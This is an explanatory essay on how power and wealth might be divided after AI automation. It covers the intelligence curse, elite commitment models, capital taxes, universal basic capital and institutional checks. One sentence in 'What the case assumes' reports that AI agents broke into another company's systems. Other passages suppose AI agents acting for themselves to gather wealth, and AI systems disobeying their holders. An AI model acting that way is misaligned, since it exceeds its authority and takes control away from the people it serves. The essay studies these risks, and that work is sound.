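Luke Drago, the critic of Mechanize, and the writer Rudolf Laine call the change in governments' motives the intelligence curse. They took the name from the resource curse, the tendency of some governments with oil revenue to neglect their citizens. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's schooling and collects an extra $400,000 in tax over the career that follows. The schooling pays for itself even if the government doesn't care about children. Once AI does the work, the extra tax disappears and only the $150,000 cost remains. The government then no longer loses revenue if it stops paying, though it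 may continue because voters insist or because it cares about children.

Rivalry between states would then work against citizens. For the past two centuries, a state that wanted to keep up with its neighbours had to educate its people and let them trade and invent. After automation, Laine argues, a state could gain more by moving money from schools and hospitals to data centres. Automation would therefore remove a motive that led even indifferent governments to treat their citizens well, though this can't be the only motive, since governments already support many people who will never work again.

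Laine thinks capital will matter more after automation, because it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money today. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. The best people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their work than about a higher offer. But anyone with enough chips can copy an AI system that proves brilliant.

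He therefore expects people who are rich when full automation arrives to keep a permanent advantage, while everyone else loses the chance to rise by being good at something. He thinks a basic income would keep people fed but wouldn't restore that chance. This partly conflicts with the idea that power will follow capability rather than wealth, because if the best AI is for sale, whoever has the most money can also have the most capability. But money isn't enough when a developer refuses to sell, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2 for customers that fail its checks.

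### Promises that an elite has no reason to keep

A public that foresaw all this could demand payment in advance or a promise of permanent payments. Acemoglu and Robinson, the economists who modeled captured democracy, have a theory of why such promises can fail. They developed it to explain why nineteenth-century elites facing revolution sometimes gave people the vote, even though handing out money instead would have kept the elites in power.

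The difficulty is a commitment problem, in which people don't believe a promise because its maker will have no reason to keep it later. The poor can threaten to revolt only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war. They know that an elite will pay while the threat lasts and stop when it passes.

In a small version of the model with invented numbers, the elite can transfer at most 10 to the poor each period. People value a payment one period away at 0.9 of the same payment today, and a successful revolt is worth 60 to the poor. The poor are threatening to revolt now, and the threat returns each later period with probability *q*.

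The elite pays 10 today. In each later period it pays 10 only if the threat has returned, so the promise is worth

10 + 10*q*(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 10 + 90*q*.

With the vote, the poor can set the transfer themselves and collect 10 in every period, which is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, or 100.

| What the elite offers | Worth to the poor | Prevents a revolt worth 60? | Prevents a revolt worth 5? |
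|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers, threat returns with probability 0.6 | 64 | Yes | Yes |
| Transfers, threat returns with probability 0.2 | 28 | No | Yes |
| One payment, threat never returns | 10 | No | Yes |
| The vote | 100 | Yes | Yes |

Promised transfers are enough only if the threat returns at least 56% of the time. A well-organised working class that could threaten the elite in most years might therefore settle for money, while a weaker one with a single good opportunity would have to insist on the vote.

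Suppose automation now cuts the value of revolt from 60 to 5, because strikers have no work to withhold and machines guard the elite. The elite can end the threat by paying 5 once, even if everyone knows it will never pay again, so it has no reason to offer the vote.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite can also use force. Suppose granting the vote would cost the elite 100 and repression with human soldiers would cost 120. The elite would rather grant the vote. If machines reduce the cost of repression to 30, the elite will prefer repression, even when a revolt would still be worth 60 to the poor. Automation can therefore weaken the public by making revolt less rewarding or by making repression cheaper.

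People in many countries already have the vote. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, applied this reasoning to such countries in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). Democracy was rare before industrialisation, and he suggests that automation could remove some of the conditions that later made it common. In the model, abolishing the vote saves the elite 100. Before automation, with the threat returning 20% of the time, abolition would cause a revolt because the elite could promise the poor only 28. After automation, the elite could abolish the vote, pay 5 and keep 95.

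That gives an elite a motive to cancel elections, but not necessarily an opportunity. Elected governments command the police and the army, so an elite would have to win control of those forces first. Wealthy people would also have to agree on who would rule afterwards. Garfinkel's argument is strongest for countries where elections are already weak, and for the long run, when someone would have many chances to try.

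The same arithmetic applies to what the public should ask for while it still has leverage. If people expect this to be the last time they can threaten a revolt, a promise of future payments is worth only the 10 they get today, so they should hold out for control. But control is also worth less if they expect to lose it. A vote that lasts five periods is worth 41, compared with 60 for a revolt, and it has to last nine periods to be worth more than the revolt. Any concession made before automation, whether it is a vote, shares or a constitutional right to an income, is valuable only if people can still defend it afterwards.

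Amodei accepts most of this diagnosis. He writes that democracy depends on the population being necessary to the economy, and he worries that the concentration of wealth is already harming politics. John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about 2% of American GDP, or around $600 billion today, and Musk has roughly $700 billion. But Amodei still wants progressive taxation and more philanthropy, which he thinks would help rebalance power as well as income. He calls such measures ways to buy time, and hopes that AI itself will help people redesign the economy in that time.

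People may resist before that happens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts such as Kulveit's include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that in them society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This is plausible in the model, because people who expect a revolt to be worth 5 later have a reason to revolt while it is worth 60. Jedlička relies on historical analogies and doesn't estimate how likely such resistance is to occur or succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion against it.

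### Why shares may not preserve control

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, gives five reasons to doubt that owning capital would keep people in control if nobody needed their work. Ownership seems the natural remedy because owners can collect dividends without working. Millidge compares humanity to the landed aristocracies that entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power but still lost their dominance.

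1. The valuable kind of capital changes. Aristocrats owned farmland, and most of the new wealth came from factories and railways. Owners of today's companies may find that the new wealth comes from kinds of asset that don't exist yet.
2. Nobody can buy a slice of everything. An index fund holds established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones that outsiders can't easily invest in.
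3. Owners can't capture all the value they make possible. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of it. He had no idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept most of the profit.
4. Newcomers reinvest what they keep. Even a small loss of value to them compounds, and faster growth speeds it up.
5. Shareholders have little control over managers, who know the business and think about it all day. AI managers would work faster than their owners could follow.

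To illustrate the fourth reason, suppose the original owners lose 1% of their share of the economy in each round of investment. After *n* rounds they have 0.99 to the power *n* of their starting share, so it halves in about 69 rounds. That takes about 69 years if each round lasts a year, but less than six if AI businesses plan, build and reinvest within a month. Millidge thinks real owners lose far more than 1%, and that incumbents today probably capture less than half of the new value. At a loss of 5% a round, the original owners' share halves in 14 rounds.

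The owners could still become much richer, even with half their original share. If the economy doubles every ten rounds, it is about 120 times larger after 69 rounds, so that half is worth about 60 times what they started with. Millidge expects most people to live better than they do now during this period. He also thinks human political power would outlast human economic power, and that governments would share out a good part of the surplus.

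In Millidge's account, AI systems gain rather than a human elite, because he assumes that some AI agents act for themselves, keep part of what they earn and invest it. If the systems instead stay obedient and belong to people, the value that old owners lose goes to new owners, such as the founders of AI companies. A commenter on the essay used Millidge's own comparison to argue that if industrialists and workers had been like fully obedient AI, aristocrats who held some share of the capital would have had the same share of those people devoted to making them richer.

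If AI systems were obedient, the third and fourth reasons would lose much of their force for humanity as a whole. The fifth would still apply to ordinary shareholders, because obedient systems could take orders from the chief executive. A household that owns a millionth of an AI company is even less likely than a Victorian landowner to know what the managers are doing.

Laine and Millidge also disagree about today's rich. Laine expects AI to entrench their advantage, while Millidge expects newcomers to overtake them. The outcome depends on whether new kinds of business start without money from existing fortunes, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, or whether the current rich can pay for enough AI labour to pursue every promising idea themselves. People who start with very little do not benefit in either forecast.

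### What happened to the aristocrats

Millidge says the aristocracy took 100 to 200 years to decline. British history fits that, though aristocrats kept their wealth and offices longer than the comparison might suggest. In *Men of Property* (1981), the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's very richest men until about 1880, over a century after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill. Some landowners owned resources that industry needed. The Duke of Bridgewater had coal under his land and built a canal to carry it to Manchester, and the Grosvenor family still owns much of Mayfair.

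Aristocrats held on to political office for about as long. Lord Salisbury governed as prime minister from the House of Lords until 1902, and the Lords could veto most laws until 1911. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) dates the collapse from the 1880s. By then cheap imported grain was cutting farm rents, and in 1884 Parliament gave the vote to many more working men. It increased death duties in 1894.

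Richer industrialists were thus only part of the cause. Voters also used the state to take some of the landowners' wealth and most of their privileges, as believers in redistribution would hope. But these voters were also the miners, dockers and soldiers on whom Britain depended. If the lost-leverage argument is right, we should expect such voters to win and people without such work to fail.

Family wealth faded more slowly than political dominance. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced rare surnames through English probate records from 1858 to 2012, and estimated that roughly 70 to 75% of a family's wealth advantage passed from each generation to the next. At that rate, about a fifth of the advantage remains after five generations. The study covered rich families of all kinds, but its results suggest that a class can lose control of a country while its descendants stay comfortable. Millidge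 acknowledges this possibility and compares it to what he expects for humanity.

Elsewhere, landowners lost their estates suddenly, in Russia after the revolution of 1917 and in Prussia when the Soviet occupation broke up the Junkers' estates in 1945. In both cases, this happened because the states that enforced their titles had collapsed or surrendered and the new authorities did not need the old owners, not simply because newcomers had outgrown them.

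The century this took in Britain may also be a poor guide to timing. An economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about seven times larger in a century. At 20% a year, the top of the range that Amodei considers, the same growth takes 11 years. If growth displaces old owners, the same change could happen within two or three election cycles, but if elections, taxes and wars displace them, the pace will depend on those instead.

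The Russian and Prussian cases most closely match an objection from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. He objects to forecasts in which machines do all the work under today's property law, because he thinks that combination is unlikely. Laine's prediction of permanent fortunes is open to this objection, and so is any plan to protect people by giving them shares, since shares depend on the same law.

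Thompson's objection leaves open who would rewrite the law. Voters might, if most of them had lost their jobs and a few people owned everything. The public would then still have power, and the pessimists would be wrong about the most important point. Or whoever controlled the machines might stop honouring everyone else's claims, in which case power would follow capability rather than ownership.

### What the case assumes

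Capable AI systems give their holder power only if they obey. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that obedience was far from assured. A ruler who replaced soldiers with such systems would still risk disobedience, now from the machines. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours lists distrust of AI among the reasons power might stay spread out, because people who want to seize power may fear that the systems will turn on them. Disobedient systems wouldn't necessarily help the public, though, because they would lead towards the futures that Kulveit and Millidge describe, in which human elites lose control as well.

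The holder also has to need very few people. AI developers at the end of 2026 still depended on chip factories, power companies and their own staff. Partial automation can give the remaining workers more leverage. If machines do 95% of the work at a port and crane mechanics do the rest, a mechanics' strike still closes the port. But the owner has to satisfy only the mechanics, and can afford to pay them very well. Most people could therefore lose their leverage long before machines do everything.

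Finally, the holder must face no rival that has equally good systems and is willing to use them against it. Amodei argues that defences against AI drones, cyberattacks or propaganda will work only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. He fears that whoever is ahead could use each generation of AI to build the next and pull further ahead.

An equal rival might stop a country from ruling the world and still not protect the people who live there. Amodei imagines several autocratic powers, none able to defeat the others, each repressing a population that has no powerful AI of its own. Those people would benefit from the rivalry if one of the powers wanted their support, but if the lost-leverage argument is right, they would have little to offer in return. Competition would help them more directly if it kept the strongest models on general sale, which Hadshar gives as another reason power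 might not concentrate.

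## The case that power follows ownership, so ownership can be spread

If anyone can still buy the use of the strongest AI systems, whoever has the most money can use the most of them. Power would then follow ownership of the machines, companies and land that bring in the money. Governments already tax what people own and could redistribute more of it to everyone else.

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would let the gap between owners of capital and everyone else grow indefinitely. They define capital as everything productive apart from labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. In their view, only a worldwide tax on capital, rising steeply with wealth, could then keep wealth and pre-tax income from becoming extremely unequal.

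### Why accumulation used to limit itself

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth concentrates over generations until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks up the fortunes. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. A carpenter gains a lot from one hammer and almost nothing from a fifth. As owners accumulated tools, each tool earned less, while workers with more tools produced and earned more.

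The strength of this effect depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machines. Accumulating capital raises the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners instead of workers, if the elasticity is above 1 (capital and labour are gross substitutes), and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1 (they are gross complements).

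In the standard formula, if capital per worker grows *m*-fold, the ratio of capital income to wages is multiplied by *m* to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. Suppose the capital share is one third, so owners get 50 cents for every dollar of wages, and capital per worker grows tenfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so owners get 5 cents per dollar of wages and the capital share falls to about 5%. If the elasticity is 2, the exponent is ½, so owners get $1.58 per dollar of wages and the share rises to about 61%.

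| Capital per worker | Capital share, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 times as much | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.05% | 33% | 94% |

After the tenfold increase, workers' wages roughly double with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 72% with an elasticity of 2. But the owners' total income falls by about 80% in the first case and grows more than fivefold in the second.

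A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, cited by Trammell and Patel, found that capital has not easily replaced labour, at least in the United States. The capital share in rich countries has also mostly stayed between 20 and 40%, which would be unlikely if machines had been good substitutes for people throughout. Piketty's main counterexample is that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century, yet the capital share dipped, when it should have risen if capital were a poor substitute for labour. Trammell and Patel point out that both countries were regulating capital unusually heavily at the time.

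Full automation would move the economy into the last column, because robots would do the work without human operators, so owners could keep adding them without running short of workers.

### Why the gap would keep growing

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

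People don't hold the same mix of assets, though. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making or running robots. Company shares stand to gain much more, but far fewer people own them. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6% and the bottom half owned 1%. Even if everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient for share ownership would be 0.90. Since shareholdings vary enormously within the richest 1%, Trammell and Patel think the true figure is much higher.

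Fortunes would also grow at different rates. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year with the help of the same AI adviser. The first spends half its returns, so its wealth grows by 5% a year. The second spends a tenth, so its wealth grows by 9%. After 50 years the second family is about 6.5 times as rich as the first. Today the second family's savings would also push up other people's wages, but in a fully automated economy they wouldn't.

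The rich may also earn higher returns, because they can invest in fast-growing private companies that, as Millidge noted, outsiders can't easily buy into. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. AI could help small savers pool their money or judge a secretive company's value, but Trammell and Patel doubt this would completely close the gap in returns.

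Two older ways of catching up would disappear. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing machines for underused workers to operate, and young people have saved from their wages. Without valuable labour, a country's relative income would depend mostly on its initial capital, and a person's on what their parents left them. Trammell and Patel also expect fewer new fortunes to displace old ones, because AI systems would do the entrepreneurs' work and someone would own those systems. They therefore expect whoever is rich at the transition to stay ahead, as Laine does and Millidge does not.

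### How far labour's share could fall

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way but doubts it will reach 100%. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people, or capital to grow without limit. Capital could grow without limit only if each additional machine earned enough to cover its yearly loss of value and reward savers for waiting, however many machines already existed. Fast progress makes this harder, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, machines have to keep earning 33% a year. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80%.

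Even that would cut workers' share of income from about two thirds to 30% or less. So the case for worrying about ownership doesn't depend on the extreme outcome, although Trammell and Patel's prediction of endless divergence does.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Albrecht asks how easily machines can replace workers when the scenario assumes they already have. His deeper objection is to Trammell and Patel, who assume that humans will continue to own the capital, that someone will enforce property rights at any scale, and that governments will be able to collect taxes. He thinks their conclusion follows from these assumptions by simple arithmetic, but he doesn't find the assumptions believable. If AI systems can own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it, because they will be the best investors. He doesn't mind inequality in itself, and would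 happily take a thousand times his current wealth while other people own galaxies, but he thinks people are right to fear that great wealth turns into power.

Wages are a separate question. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy that needs many kinds of task. Machines can do every task below some level of difficulty, and on those tasks one unit of machine work replaces one unit of human work. If machines have nine times people's total working capacity, people remain scarcer than machines until machines can do 90% of the tasks. Beyond that point, some people have to do work that machines can also do, so a unit of human work earns only as much as a unit of machine work.

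Building more machines postpones that point, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if enough difficult tasks always remain, but they collapse once machines can do everything. Trammell thinks wages could rise even then, because machines' advantage over people will vary by task, and people could specialise where it is smallest. Workers' living standards differ between the two models, but in both, owners could end up with almost all income.

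People may also want some things only from other people. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They paid much more for a unique print if a human had made it. When 500 copies existed, the human-made print lost a lot of its value, while the price of the AI-made one stayed the same. Imas thinks buyers valued a connection with the artist. The same motive could keep doctors, tutors and others in work if enough clients want a human to deliver the service, even if machines do all the underlying work. Imas considers this possible but declines to predict it, because economists lack data on how much extra people would pay for a human.

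*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, 2026) shows that even a mild taste for human-made goods could, in principle, keep wages high. In its example, machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1 more, and each additional item of either kind adds less than the last. Suppose each person can have one unit of human-made goods. If each person also has one unit of machine-made goods, workers get 9% of spending. Their share rises to 52% with five units of machine-made goods and 99% with ten, because machine-made goods become so plentiful that they cost almost nothing.

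He still expects the labour share to fall towards zero. New machine-made goods keep appearing, so people may never tire of them. In the interview he imagines a medieval Mongolian economist predicting that people will eventually have enough yoghurt, yurts and horses and spend the rest of their money on singers. People have since found plenty of other things to buy. Buyers also never have enough of some machine-made goods, because they want more than their rivals have. If the larger robot army always wins, states could keep raising the share of income they spend on armies. And a few people who always want more capital would save more than everyone else and eventually own most of it.

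### What the labour market shows so far

By June 2026 Imas saw no wave of job losses in the data. He told Patel that employment among Americans of prime working age was higher than at any time except the peak around 2000. He cited work by Yale's Budget Lab in which "you really have to squint" to see any effect of AI. Hiring of junior software developers was slightly below its earlier trend, while demand for senior ones may have risen. Imas was summarising other people's research in conversation, and he complained that economists lack the data to track which jobs are appearing and disappearing.

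The evidence on labour's share of income is mixed. Trammell and Patel report that the capital share in American business outside farming has recently risen as high as 44%. Imas mentions work suggesting that the labour share would not have fallen at all if statisticians had kept their accounting methods constant. A 2025 study by Minniti and colleagues found that the labour share fell in European regions as AI development advanced.

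Workers can also suffer losses that employment totals don't show. From about 1920 to 1940, telephone companies replaced their operators with automatic exchanges. Many of the operators found other work, but at lower pay.

Trammell and Patel expect labour to remain valuable as long as production needs it anywhere, so neither full employment nor the loss of a few junior jobs would settle the dispute. A better early sign would be an industry in which nearly all the income along the supply chain, from the mine to the finished product, goes to the owners of machines. Trammell says that owners' share of that income in American computers and electronics has been stable at around half.

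### What a government could tax

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier if democracy lasts. Governments today have to let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start companies, but robots work without that incentive. Voters also tend to think that people deserve inherited wealth less than wages.

Trammell and Patel mainly propose an annual tax on large fortunes or on the income from them. This would slow growth. If machines return 20% a year and their owners reinvest everything, the capital stock grows 38-fold in 20 years. If the state takes a quarter of the returns and people spend the money, it grows 16-fold. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth because they see no other way to keep the ownership of capital itself from concentrating.

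Albrecht objects that until machines replace everyone, workers would end up paying a capital tax. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, a 10% tax means firms have to pay investors 11% more. Firms then use less capital, which makes workers less productive and lowers their wages. The table applies the earlier formula to a country with a national income of $100, ignoring depreciation.

| Effect of a 10% tax on capital income | Capital share one third, elasticity 0.5 | Capital share 70%, elasticity 2 |
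|---|---|---|
| Capital stock falls by | 8% | 47% |
| Total wages fall by | $3.60 | $5.70 |
| The tax raises | $3.40 | $4.10 |

Workers lose in both cases even if they get all the revenue, and they lose more where machines replace them easily. Equal payments could still help the lowest earners, though. The result also depends on savers not accepting a lower return. Trammell and Patel expect the largest owners to save almost everything, and if such people save regardless of the tax, they pay more of it themselves. At full automation, hardly any wages are left to reduce, so the harm is slower growth. Mowshowitz adds that by then the economy would be so large that a tiny tax could keep everyone in comfort.

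Taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing capital during its owner's lifetime. People generally care less about their heirs' spending than about their own, and around half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and top up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. Mowshowitz replies that the tax would raise nothing if the very rich stopped dying.

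A flat tax on consumption, paid back equally to everyone, doesn't penalise saving, but it takes little from a fortune whose owner keeps investing. Someone who earns $20 billion from capital and spends $100 million would pay $25 million under a 25% consumption tax and $5 billion under a 25% tax on capital income. Trammell and Patel concede that the flat consumption tax is efficient in a capital-driven economy, but calculate that capital ownership would still concentrate completely. They also suggest making the rich spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, though Mowshowitz thinks this would encourage enormous waste.

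Land has the advantage that nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it in response to a tax. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of income, so a government that took all of that and shared it out would give each person only that share of the average income.

### Why a tax on AI output fades

Governments could also tax AI directly. A tax on AI output, or token tax, applies to the text that a model reads and writes. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare it with taxes on hardware. In their model, production needs physical capital (including chips and robots) and instructions for using it. People or AI software can supply the instructions, and once AI can do every essential task, it can supply all of them.

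Hardware and software are gross complements, so whichever becomes relatively scarcer earns a growing share of income. Growiec and colleagues assume that hardware will be scarcer. A company can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it owns, but it has to build each additional chip or robot. Suppose software and hardware each earn half of all income and their elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If the supply of software grows tenfold relative to hardware, software's share falls to 9%, and if it grows a hundredfold, to 1%. A 50% tax on software would then raise only 0.5% of national income, compared with 49.5% for the same tax on hardware.

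An equal payment to everyone leaves the dollar gap between rich and poor unchanged, so the effect on inequality depends mostly on who pays for it. The table shows the long-run results for an economy in which AI does all essential work and remains under its owners' control. Each tax pays for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives every citizen income-earning assets, such as shares.

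| Policy | Inequality in ownership | Inequality in income after taxes and payments |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls |
| Tax on capital or compute, with UBI | No change | Falls |
| Permits for compute and robots, with UBI | No change | Falls |
| Tax on energy or land, with UBI | No change | Falls somewhat |
| Tax on consumption, with UBI | No change | Falls somewhat |
| Tax on AI output, with UBI | No change | No change |

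The permits come from Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal that includes a five-year pause. Governments would cap the number of chips and robots, auction the right to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would pay before they built anything, which makes the charge harder to evade. The model doesn't include land or energy, so the result for taxes on them rests on an analogy with the capital tax.

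The AI output tax fails only in the long run. As long as AI companies earn a lot, it reduces inequality, possibly by more than a capital tax would, because fewer people own AI software than own capital in general. That period could be long if a few developers have the only good models and charge high prices for them. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave this monopoly power out of their model.

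The bottleneck assumption has other weak points. Software's share vanishes only if software keeps outgrowing hardware. Yet Growiec and colleagues also assume that hardware, instructions and output all grow at the same rate in the long run, which would hold the shares constant in their own example formula. The historical evidence for hardware is mixed too. In the interview, Patel cites research showing that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen as transistors have multiplied. But he also notes that Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, despite better chips and far more computing power, because smarter models have made each chip more useful. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns at first and ordinary ones after enough investment. If they are right, revenue from a tax on compute alone would also fade, while a broader capital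 tax would keep raising money.

### What citizens would receive, and what they would control

Trammell and his colleague Anson Ho, both of the research organisation Epoch AI, argue that the choice between these schemes is mainly about control. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank five arrangements by how much control over capital they give individuals:

1. Under philanthropy, owners give money away because they choose to, or because other owners expect it of them.
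2. Under UBI, the government sends everyone cash. Citizens influence companies only by voting for the people who tax and regulate them.
3. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and distributes or spends the returns. It can also vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends wherever a company moves.
4. Under UBC, citizens own the shares themselves and collect the dividends directly.
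5. Under UBC with kill switches, each citizen also has a device that can direct, shut down or even destroy some of the equipment they own.

Windfall pledges fit between the first two. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits above an extreme level, such as 1% of world output, which is now about $1.1 trillion a year. A company that made $2.1 trillion in profit and had pledged half the excess would owe $500 billion, or roughly $60 for each person on Earth. A signed contract is more binding than charity, but the recipients would own no share of the company and would need a court able to enforce the contract.

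The ranking is approximate. An elected government that uses its wealth fund's votes aggressively may give the public more influence than millions of scattered shareholders have, especially if their shares carry no votes. The ranking is also a poor guide to how much money people get, which depends on the size of the scheme.

The difference becomes important if a government stops paying.

| Scheme | What a citizen could still do | What would leave the citizen with nothing |
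|---|---|---|
| UBI | Vote, protest, sue, and live on savings | The government ignores voters and courts |
| Wealth fund | The same, and demand that a later government resume payments from the fund | The government spends the fund or keeps its returns |
| UBC | Collect dividends from the companies, and use any votes the shares carry | The government seizes the shares, or companies stop paying and no court acts |
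| UBC with kill switches | The same, and shut down the machines | Someone disables the switches, or machines guard the equipment |

Imas worries that people who depend on a cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power, and thinks UBC would make them ordinary shareholders. But he and Patel also note that the government has to choose the shares. If it hands out Anthropic stock and an unknown robotics company wins, everyone's dividends disappear. An index fund would reduce that risk but still leave out private companies.

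Growiec and colleagues say people must not be able to sell or accumulate their UBC assets, or ownership would become concentrated again. This leaves citizens without a lump sum to fall back on or take abroad. In return, their payments keep up with the economy automatically. If the economy grows by 20% a year and a UBI stays fixed, within ten years the UBI is worth a sixth as much relative to average income. Capital owners would have a reason to lobby against raising it.

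People given cash could buy their own protection, such as bonds, voting shares or a family farm. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might still provide assets rather than cash. Many people would save too little. Concentrated ownership threatens everyone, so each person who owns capital also protects their neighbours. And a state can manage investments or install kill switches more cheaply than millions of individuals can.

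The kill switch is the only one of the five schemes meant to replace the power to strike. If a million people each switched off a delivery robot, they would lose its earnings, as strikers lose wages, but the owners of the shops it served would lose money too. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea can sound cartoonish and that switches on critical infrastructure would be dangerous. An army of robots could also take the equipment back, so the switches would work best against a government or company that still needed the machines and didn't yet control the police.

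Trammell and Patel suggest more generally that people can have power from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed. AI might give more people destructive abilities, such as engineering viruses, and a society could perhaps find a safer form of this power that still gave everyone a say. Kulveit replies that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. Such a state would also have a reason to restrict a large population that could attack it.

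Trammell and Ho doubt that people need this kind of threat, since rich taxpayers already support many people who do little paid work, and keep paying partly because the law punishes nonpayment. Automation would test whether such a system can survive when almost everyone receives support. Past transfers and the schemes governments are now considering are also relevant to this question.

### When capital can leave

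A country that taxes capital heavily may lose it. Few investors move an existing factory abroad, but they can stop replacing its machines and build their next factory elsewhere.

Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and from then on the investor puts all returns from both into the other. Suppose each country starts with 1 unit of capital. At a 5% annual return, the total grows from 2 units to 3 in about 8.3 years, which leaves 2 units in the low-tax country and 1 in the high-tax country. At a 100% return, this takes about seven months, and by the end of the year the low-tax country has three times as much capital as the high-tax country. Their essay says it has twice as much by then.

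| Annual return | Annual depreciation | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8.3 years |
| 100% | None | 7 months |
| 5% after depreciation | 30% | 1 year |

The last row uses an estimate of AI chip depreciation that Trammell and Patel cite. After a year the high-tax country has 0.7 units left. The investor's total has grown to 2.1, so the low-tax country has 1.4, twice as much. A government that taxes data centres could therefore lose them quickly even without explosive growth.

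Automation would also make much of today's capital easier to move. Factories now need skilled workers nearby, but robot factories could operate in empty regions, in international waters or even in space. Tax havens are now mostly small economies that larger countries can punish with little harm to themselves. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that hid American customers. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it, so Trammell and Patel want states to agree on a common tax before that happens.

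Mowshowitz thinks a major power could already impose capital controls or force smaller countries to cooperate, if the people in charge wanted to. He is much more worried about who those people will be once voters have no economic or military value. Albrecht points out that even a perfect worldwide agreement would only stop investors from moving their capital, and they could still avoid the tax by saving less.

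A single country has some options that don't depend on where the machines are. It can tax land, which can't be moved, and consumption, which can be taxed where the shopper is. Under UBC, citizens who already own shares in a company receive dividends wherever it moves. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to make companies contribute to a UBC fund in proportion to their sales in the country. An AI company that moved its data centres out to sea would still have to contribute if it wanted to sell there. But this only works if customers have money to spend, and if automated companies came to sell mostly to one another, access to one country's shoppers would be worth little to them.

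## The case that coalitions and institutions keep power divided

A tax on AI companies works only if somebody can make them pay, and some writers expect governments and rivals to keep that ability. They argue that a company or state with the best AI would still need permission, customers and staff, and that others could join forces against it if it tried to dominate them.

### From capability to power

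The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case for institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI, as they have with other powerful technologies, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs.

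The argument depends on the difference between what a system can do and what people let it do. Suppose a hospital has a model that could diagnose patients and order drugs. If the hospital lets the model read records but leaves the ordering to doctors, the model is just as capable but has much less power. *AI as Normal Technology* proposes several such controls, including audits, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege" (giving a system only the access it needs for its task). According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the main disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is over this distinction, because they assume that a more capable model will also be more powerful.

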